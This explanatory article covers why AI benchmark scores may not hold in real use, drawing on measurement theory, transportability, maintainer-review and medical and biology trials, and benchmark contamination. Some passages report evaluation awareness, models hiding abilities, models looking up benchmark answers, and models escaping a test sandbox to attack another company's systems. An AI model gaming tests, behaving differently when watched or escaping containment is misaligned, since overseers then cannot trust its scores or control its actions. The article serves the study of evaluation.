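# When AI Test Results Can Be Trusted: The Limits of Evaluations Run in Artificial or Contaminated Settings

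## What does it mean for a test result to hold only under certain conditions?

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI model a set of tasks, score its responses and draw a conclusion about the model from the score. A *benchmark* is a reusable evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule. Many current benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers consult the results before they release a model, and companies consult them before they buy access to one. Regulators use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of systemic risk.

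Few people who read a test score care about the test tasks themselves. If a model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, the score covers only those 500 questions, but the reader may want to know how well the model will answer the questions that a hospital's patients send next month. The *test conditions* are everything that the evaluators held fixed when they obtained the score: the tasks, the scoring rule, the tools and budget, the prompts, the model version and the date. The *target conditions* are the real situation that the score should inform. A result holds only under certain conditions when it is accurate for the test conditions but may be wrong for the target conditions.

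### The measured value and the target quantity

Before anyone can say how wrong a score is, they have to name the number they wanted. This is the *target quantity*: the success rate on real tasks, for example, or the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. "Reasoning ability" is not yet a target quantity, because nobody has said what to count. Once there is something to count, the score splits up as follows:

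$$\text{measured value} = \text{target quantity} + \text{systematic difference} + \text{sampling noise}$$

Sampling noise is variation due to chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A different selection of similar questions would also have produced a slightly different score. The systematic difference is the gap that would remain without this variation. The distinction is standard in measurement science. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the field's international vocabulary, lists systematic and random measurement error as separate terms.

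A hypothetical coding assistant completes 68% of the jobs its users bring to it. It succeeds on 75% of tasks like those in the test, which are tidier. The systematic difference is 7 percentage points. The noise depends on the number of test tasks, *n*. For independent tasks, the standard error of a success rate *p* is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) presents the formulas for language-model tests, including those for questions that come in related clusters. This example assumes that the score is exactly 75% for every test size.

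| Tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Contains the true 68%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 66.5–83.5% | Yes |
| 400 | 2.2 | 70.8–79.2% | No |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 74.2–75.8% | No |

Running a hundred times as many tasks cut the noise to a tenth but did not change the 7-point bias. The error bar therefore narrowed around the wrong value, and someone who looks only at the error bar will trust the score more even though the interval now excludes the true value more clearly.

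Real evaluations have this problem too. Many evaluators use a second language model, a "judge", to grade the answers. If the judge overrates long answers, grading more answers doesn't remove the error. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows this with a short derivation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Across his safety and ideology applications, conventional standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, conventional 95% intervals covered the right value less often as the number of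 items grew. Messing treats the choice of judge as another source of variance, but for a single score from a single judge, the judge's leniency is a constant offset, like the 7 points above. More varied grading does help. On the safety items, using three prompts and three judges lowered the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

The uncertainty in a test result also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repeated runs will give a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions were included in the set, and repeated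 runs cannot remove that uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy may still differ from the target quantity, because it covers only questions of the same kind as those in the test.

### Construct validity and external validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency it is named for. *External validity* is the degree to which a result from the test conditions holds under other conditions. Both terms now appear in an official guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity.

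Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives one example of poor construct validity and one of poor external validity. Suppose the makers of a coding benchmark scraped its problems from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change between runs and the benchmark passes every consistency check, but the top models are exactly those whose training data included the site. Construct validity is poor because the scores reflect memory of particular solutions. In the other example, a model scores 95% on medical questions from textbooks. Its textbook knowledge may be genuine, but it may still do badly in a clinic, where questions are noisier and the information is ambiguous, which would be a failure of external validity.

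The chapter also explains why some errors average out over a long test while others survive. It writes the response of model *i* to item *j* as

$$Y_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \gamma_j N_i + z_{ij}$$

where θ is the ability of interest, *N* is an irrelevant influence on the model's answers, λ and γ are the strengths with which the item depends on each, and *z* is whatever is peculiar to that one item. The peculiarities of single items push some responses up and others down, so they tend to cancel. An influence that many items share does not cancel. Some models favour option A in multiple-choice questions, for instance, and gain marks wherever A happens to be right. Evaluators can see the position of the answer, so they can shuffle the options and remove the bias. Memorised text is harder. If the evaluators cannot observe it, no quantity of data from that one benchmark will separate it from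 ability.

Whether a test is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it has reached human-expert mathematical reasoning. Evaluators often fail to check which claims their results support. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST research post, that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured and that some results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting".

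### Four sources of systematic difference

A test result may depend on an artificial setting or scoring rule. A learner who parks perfectly between cones in an empty yard may still scrape a car on a busy street. Scoring rules can instead understate ability. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a model that solves a logic puzzle but looks worse at logic than it is because it fails to present the answer in a complicated required format.

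**Contamination** is access to test questions, answers or close variants that raises a model's score above what its ability alone would earn, as seeing an exam paper in advance raises a pupil's mark. Leaked benchmark questions may have entered the model's training data, or the model may have found the answers online during the test.

A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and ordinary use is unlikely to contain the same cue. The International Network warns that a model may recognise a test (known as evaluation awareness) without any sign of this in its written output.

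A test can measure a model's ability only within a certain range. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg gives the same reading for someone who weighs 150 kg and someone who weighs 190 kg. Similarly, a benchmark is *saturated* when all the strong models score near the top and the score no longer separates them. A benchmark that is far too hard has the same problem with models that score near the bottom. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, calls its own readings above 16 hours unreliable. The systematic error grows the further a model's ability lies outside the test's range.

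Several of these faults can affect the same score, and their effects can cancel out. If a strict answer format lowers a model's score by five points and leaked test material raises it by five, the score is right by accident, and fixing only one fault will make it wrong.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe *capability* as what a model can do and *propensity* as what it tends to do. The same kind of transcript supports different inferences about each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A failed test is then ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found the prompt, tools or budget that would bring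 it out, a process called *elicitation*. Repeated, honest success is much less ambiguous. For propensity, one deceptive reply in a thousand test conversations shows that deception can occur, but the more closely those conversations resemble ordinary use, the better that rate predicts how often deception will occur there.

More ability normally means more success on a capability test, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the standard model of ability testing to propensities by giving each task a band of levels that produce the desired behaviour, with failure on both sides. For example, an adviser can be too cautious or too reckless. Propensities also affect scores that people read as pure capability. Romero and colleagues report that a tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge helped to predict results on question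 sets where the passage did not answer half of the questions.

The same flaw can bias capability tests and misbehaviour tests in opposite directions. If a model's training data included a coding test, its success rate on that test will be too high. If the data included a test that counts harmful replies, the model may have learned the approved replies to those prompts, which would make its measured misbehaviour rate too low. Evaluation awareness can have the same effects if a model tries harder and behaves better when it recognises a test, though a model that hid an ability would score too low on capability. An artificial setting often has the opposite effects, because clumsy tools lower capability scores and a scenario where the model can reach its goal only by causing harm raises the misbehaviour rate. Anyone deciding on a release needs to know the direction of the error as well as its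 size, since overstating a dangerous capability makes the decision more cautious, while understating misbehaviour makes an unsafe release more likely.

### How benchmark papers deal with validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, counted how often the makers of language-model benchmarks guard against such problems. The Oxford-led team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, up to 2024, for keywords, which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how its makers chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed from the results.

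Of the 445 benchmarks, 40.7% used constructed tasks, such as questions about what the speakers in an invented conversation believe, and 28.5% used nothing else. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Real material can also mislead. A school competition that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so success there would not predict success with larger numbers. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions contested. The counts in the paper's appendix (225 contested, 203 widely agreed) put that share slightly over half. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

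The figure most relevant to external validity is the 31.2% of papers with a comparison to a more realistic setting, but it overstates how common such comparisons are. According to the appendix, reviewers judged the benchmark itself to be realistic in 119 cases and found a comparison with results from a more realistic setting in only 23. Being artificial doesn't make a task bad, but without such a comparison nobody knows how its results differ systematically from those in a more realistic setting, and a larger test will not reveal the difference.

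These shares are approximate because most papers had one primary reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that the team reviewed twice (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it describes academic practice up to 2024 better than it describes the tests AI developers run before a release.

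### What an evaluator can do with a doubtful result

The coding assistant scored 75% on 400 tasks. If its evaluators begin to suspect that the tidiness of those tasks raised the score, they have five options. They can report the score as it stands, describe the test conditions, and claim nothing beyond tasks of that kind. If a comparison with real jobs puts the gap at about 7 points, they can subtract 7, but the result then includes the comparison's uncertainty. They can discard the tasks least like real jobs, though the remaining tasks may be unusual in some other way. If they are confident that tidiness adds between 0 and 10 points, they can widen the interval from 71–79% to 61–79%. Or they can withdraw the score, which makes sense when they know so little about the systematic difference that any bounds they could justify would run from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

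## When does a result from an artificial test carry over to real use?

The coding assistant passed 75% of its test tasks but only 68% of its users' jobs, and the figure might be different at another company that bought it. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a treatment in one city and want to know how well it would work in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a general theory of this problem in *External Validity*. They call a result *transportable* when researchers can calculate what it would be in a new population from the original experiment, observations of the new population and stated assumptions about how the two populations differ.

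The assumptions are the difficult part. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to list "threats", the things that might go wrong, because a list of threats looks prudent while an explicit assumption invites criticism. Researchers therefore "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". For an AI test, these are the assumptions that would justify a transfer:

1. The evaluators know which factors change the outcome, and they have recorded those factors for the test tasks and for real use.
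2. Within each kind of case, the model succeeds as often in real use as it did in the test.
3. Every kind of case that matters in real use also occurs in the test, which is known as *overlap*.
4. The evaluators and the users count the same things as success.

### Reweighting a score for a different mix of cases

Suppose the coding assistant's success depends only on whether a task is tidy or messy. A tidy task has a clear description and an obvious way to check the answer. Suppose also that the assistant passes 80% of tidy tasks and 30% of messy ones, in both the test and real use. Its overall success rate then depends on the share of tasks that are tidy.

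| Setting | Tidy tasks | Messy tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| First company | 76% | 24% | 68% |
| Second company | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Each figure in the last column is a weighted average. For the second company it is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. In general,

$$P^*(\text{success}) = \sum_z P(\text{success}\mid z)\,P^*(z)$$

where *P*(success | *z*) is the success rate that the evaluators measured on cases of kind *z*, and *P*\*(*z*) is the share of such cases in real use. Pearl and Bareinboim introduce the formula with a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. The researchers multiply the effect in each age group by that group's share of New York's population and add up the products. If the four conditions hold, the coding assistant's evaluators don't have to run it at the second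 company at all. They only have to find out how many of the company's jobs are messy.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because it gives more weight to kinds of case that were rare in the test. If the test had 400 tasks, 40 would be messy, and those 40 would determine more than half of the reweighted estimate. The standard error would rise from 2.0 points for the test score to 4.4 points for the reweighted one, so the 95% interval for the second company would run from 41% to 59%. With only 10 messy tasks, the interval would extend about 17 points either side of the estimate.

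With no messy tasks in the test, overlap fails, and the formula lacks a success rate for messy jobs. The tidy jobs contribute 0.4 × 80% = 32 points to the second company's overall success rate. The messy jobs could contribute anything from 0 to 60 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Running more tidy tasks would not narrow this range. If the evaluators can argue that messy jobs are never easier than tidy ones, the upper end falls to 80%. They could also add some messy tasks to the test, or limit their claim to tidy jobs, though limiting the claim has its own drawbacks.

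### When evaluators record the wrong factor

The formula also fails if the success rate for a kind of case differs between test and use. Such differences are common even between datasets for the same task. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (2022) notes that new methods often perform worse than expected on datasets similar to the ones in their original papers.

One cause is an unrecorded factor. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers record language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers are no older than people in Los Angeles but acquire language skills earlier, the Los Angeles result applies in New York unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would make it wrong. But if proficiency differs because New Yorkers are older,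 the researchers do need to adjust the result. They can't tell from the recorded data which explanation is right, so they have to know why the cities differ.

The same mistake can make a prediction less accurate than the original test score. Suppose the coding assistant's evaluators had recorded the length of each task's description instead of whether the task was tidy. Half of the test tasks had long descriptions. Of those tasks, 98% were tidy, compared with 82% of the tasks with short descriptions. As a result, the assistant passed 79% of the tasks with long descriptions and 71% of those with short ones. At the second company, a standard form makes every description long. Reweighting by length would therefore raise the prediction from 75% to 79%, although the true success rate there is 50%.

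Pearl and Bareinboim's remedy is a *selection diagram*, in which researchers draw the causes and effects they believe are at work and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means claiming that it is the same in both, and other people can dispute that claim. If the researchers have to mark everything, they have no grounds for transferring any result. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) addresses how to decide, for any such diagram, whether the two settings have enough in common for a result to carry over.

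Sometimes the model changes the mix of cases. A user who gets a confusing reply from a chatbot will write a different next message from one who gets a clear reply, so evaluators can't assume that this year's model will receive the same mix of messages as last year's. For factors that depend on the treatment (here, the model), Pearl and Bareinboim replace *P*\*(*z*) with the mix that the treatment would produce in the new population. Measuring that mix for a chatbot usually requires watching people use it.

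### The same tasks with a stricter standard of success

Even if the tasks are identical, a score may not carry over when users judge success differently from the test. In March 2026 METR published a study of this using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and edit files) writes a change to the project's code, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. In real use, a project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to accept, may reject a change that passes the tests if it is badly written or breaks something else.

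METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. The changes came from five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

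Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the automatic tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers accepted about 23% of their solutions, or 33% after adjustment.

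METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 changes, a 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and about 30 at the high end, so its size is less certain than the standard error implies, but a gap remains either way.

Several of METR's other choices could have affected the result:

- METR counted every change that failed the automatic tests as one that the maintainers would reject. When it checked this on 27 problems, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change.
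- It asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the comparison more generous to the models.
- It tried a looser standard, under which a change succeeded if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptance. The models' scores were still roughly half of their automatic scores.

The gap appeared in all three projects, but its adjusted size ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. An evaluator who subtracts 24 points from the score on another project is assuming that its maintainers are about as strict as the average in this study.

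The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the acceptance rate rose faster than the automatic score, though that estimate is noisy too.

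METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR trusts the finding that the automatic tests give much longer horizons, but warns that the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and that the estimates are unstable.

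METR lists further limits. It used part of one benchmark and one harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs the test. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they would normally have, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which were already part of their projects. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and METR says more recent models might have different results.

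In an earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its solutions passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to use as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, however, and finding no acceptable solutions among four is compatible with a true rate of up to about half for solutions that pass. METR also applied a stricter standard than in the later study by requiring adequate tests and documentation, and all four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own.

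Work that failed this standard still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a solution that had passed the tests, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch. The estimates were rough and came from people who had not written the original code. METR had chosen tasks whose human authors wrote many good tests, and such tasks may be more clearly defined than most software work.

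### When people act on the model's answers

Maintainers judge a model's finished work, but many users ask for advice and then have to act on it themselves. For them, the target quantity is how well they do with the advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read a description of a patient's situation, decided what care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that might be relevant. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

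When Bean and colleagues gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions.

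The transcripts show where the models' advantage was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66–73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 94.9% for the models alone. Users often left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the situation. The models could also be inconsistent. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

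Users then did little better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The researchers selected 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to match the conditions in the trial. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores for naming conditions in individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real users. Their scores for choosing care were weakly related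 to those of real users.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) divides the drop from 95% to 34% into three steps. Replacing the doctors' full descriptions with single messages from users lowered the success rate to 83%. Allowing a back-and-forth conversation lowered it to 64%, and counting the user's final answer instead of the model's lowered it to 34%.

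The first 31 points come from a lack of overlap between the test and real use, because the original test contained no messages from ordinary users and no conversations. Better benchmarks could include both. The remaining 30 points come from a different standard of success, which Raman and colleagues argue only studies with people can measure. They warn that the size of each step depends on the order of the steps. For instance, if each step removed a fixed proportion of the successes, putting the user's decision first would raise its share from 30 points to about 45.

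### Written biology and laboratory work

The gap between knowledge and use also matters for safety, because developers and governments worry that language models could help beginners make biological weapons. Models do well on written tests of the relevant knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a virology test on which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. But laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement that a written test does not cover.

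*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

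The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

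This is weak evidence that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people finished. By their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The data fit well with either a modest benefit or none, but would be hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase on a typical task.

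Zhang and colleagues found an increase of about that size on tasks done on a screen. They gave 57 novices biology problems with or without access to language models from roughly the same period, and people with access were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two ratios are not strictly comparable, because the studies had different participants and one measured accuracy on written and computer-based problems while the other measured success at laboratory tasks. Still, someone using the on-screen result to predict the laboratory result would probably have overestimated the benefit. The laboratory participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which may be because some techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

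### Poor elicitation, single attempts and old models

A common reply to findings like these is that the researchers underestimated the models. The models might have done better with improved prompts or tools, or with several attempts, and newer models might have closed the gap. METR accepts much of this about its own study. Its agents had one attempt at each problem, while human developers usually revise their work after comments from maintainers, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults in code quality. It therefore says the study does not reveal a fundamental limit on what the agents can do.

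A limit of one attempt cannot explain the results of the two trials, because Bean and colleagues let participants send as many messages as they liked, and Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts over eight weeks.

Poor elicitation probably explains part of the medical result. Bean and colleagues tested the same models on the same descriptions with and without users, and showed that the models could name the conditions but users did not get this help from them. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models working alone often did better than the novices they were assisting. But whether poor elicitation is an objection depends on what the study is meant to estimate. If a health service wants to know what will happen when the public uses a chatbot, ordinary people's prompts are part of the conditions to be tested, and better prompts from researchers would make the estimate less accurate.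 If a government wants to know the most harm that a skilled and determined person could do with a model, a test with untrained novices will give too low an estimate. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Those who used the models more heavily did not do significantly better at growing cells, which suggests that more use would not have been enough. This evidence is limited because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

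None of these studies can resolve the objection about old models. The medical trial collected its data between August and October 2024, and the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration of model, users, task and setting, which implies that a new model needs a new trial. For software, METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to finish a code change when both can respond to reviews. That comparison, run with current models, would address all three parts of the reply for coding. For medical advice, researchers would need to repeat the trial with current models and members of the public,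 and include a group trained in how to question a chatbot.

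## How much can earlier exposure to test material distort a score?

The coding assistant's 7-point gap could have a quite different cause. Suppose its 400 test tasks are no tidier than its users' jobs, but its training data included the solutions to 100 of them. If it passes 96% of those 100 tasks and 68% of the other 300, it scores 75%, exactly as before. In general,

$$\text{inflation} = \text{share of tasks leaked} \times \text{average gain on a leaked task}$$

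which here is 0.25 × 28 = 7 points. Evaluators usually know neither number, because few developers let outsiders inspect their training data. Reweighting won't help either, since the evaluators would have to know which tasks had leaked.

### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types according to which precautions fail against it.

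| Type | What gives the answer away | Precaution against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question itself, word for word or reworded, in the training data | Keep the questions private |
| Derivative | The documents from which someone wrote the question | Write questions that require several sources |
| Temporal | Later news of how the matter turned out | Ask about matters still unresolved when training ended |
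| Distributional | Many training problems with the same pattern | Change names and numbers and see whether the score drops |
| Acquired | An answer that the model finds during the test | Isolate the test and read the transcripts |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. Suppose researchers write confidential genetics questions based on published case reports. The model hasn't seen the questions, but it may have read the reports. If a question asks which gene probably causes a disease, given the evidence available ten years ago, the model may have read later research that identified the gene. It may also know the pattern of the questions well enough to answer without the reasoning they are meant to test. If it can search the web during the test, it may find the answers.

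Paraphrased test questions count as direct contamination, because keeping the questions private would have prevented them too. They are harder to detect because filters that look for matching wording miss them. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on such paraphrases raised a model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level.

Whether earlier exposure counts as contamination depends on the claim the score is used to support. If a model was trained on the case reports used in a test, its score is a fair measure of its knowledge of the medical literature but a misleading measure of its ability to work out the cause of a disease from raw evidence.

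The precautions have drawbacks. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that outsiders can't easily verify results on private questions, that constantly renewing questions makes it hard to compare models over time, and that rewording can change a question's difficulty. They propose releasing each question as a model's internal representation instead of text. Models could then answer the question but not learn from it, though researchers would still have to make the method work across different models.

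Few publications say which types of contamination their authors checked for. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read system cards (the reports that developers publish with a model), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 5% fully reported on direct contamination and none covered all five types. The coders often disagreed about acquired contamination, mostly about whether the model had any way to find answers during the test, so this part of the coding scheme still needs clearer rules.

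### Answers found during the test

Acquired contamination occurs during a particular run of a test. Benchmark makers can't rule it out in advance, because it depends on which tools the evaluators provide and what the model does with them. A coding agent may find the correct fix in the project's version history or the whole benchmark on the web. A model may also escape its isolated test environment, as models in a cybersecurity test did in July 2026. They attacked another company's systems, though accounts differ on whether they obtained an answer key.

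BrowseComp is especially exposed to this problem. Its 1,266 questions test whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, so evaluators can't disconnect the model from it. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores after an improved detection system flagged more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports three more such answers in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

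In a second set-up, where one agent delegated the research to others, the system flagged 11 answers. This time Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions. The model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and the score fell by 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that 5 of 11 flagged answers remained correct on a second run. A model that found a leaked answer may therefore have been able to work it out anyway, and evaluators who count every such answer as a failure will underestimate the model. But these corrections cover only the cases the detection system caught.

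The effect may be much larger in coding. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes Cursor's study of Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reportedly found that the model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor sealed the version histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If these second-hand figures are right, looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14. Some of that drop may not be due to contamination, because restricting internet access also makes it harder to consult ordinary documentation.

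### Comparing original questions with new ones

Evaluators can tell from a transcript whether a model looked up an answer, but not what it learned in training. They could compare models trained before and after a benchmark's release, but the later models are usually more capable as well. There may also be no earlier models to compare. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) covers 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for 9 of the benchmarks, none of the models was trained before the release.

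Researchers usually compare the same model's results on old and new questions. In 2024 one team wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems matched in style and difficulty to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school arithmetic. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower for some model families and almost unchanged for others. ConStat, also from 2024, added reference models to this kind of comparison. If the reference models also do worse on the new questions, those questions are probably just harder.

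Other detectors look for signs of memorisation, such as unusual confidence in the wording of a test question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on models they contaminated themselves. They trained a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. This raised its average score by 8.82 points compared with the same training without the test questions.

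Some detectors worked well at first. The best gave a leaked question a higher score than an unleaked one about 89% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%), but it needed information about the training data that outsiders rarely have. Wang and colleagues then briefly trained the contaminated model on clean questions using reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Detection became less accurate, yet the model still scored 5 points higher than a clean model with the same extra training. In a second experiment, they leaked the questions in the last training step of a model that could already reason, and almost all the detectors did little better than guessing. A developer could therefore inflate a score without leaving much evidence.

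### How CleanScore separates exposure from difficulty

CleanScore needs no access to training data. Opoku and Banahene drew 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They had a language model write two new versions of each. The GSM8K versions have different names and sentences but the same numbers, logic and answer. For each question *i*, the audit calculates

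$$D_i = Y_{i,\text{original}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Y_{i,\text{new 1}} + Y_{i,\text{new 2}}\right)$$

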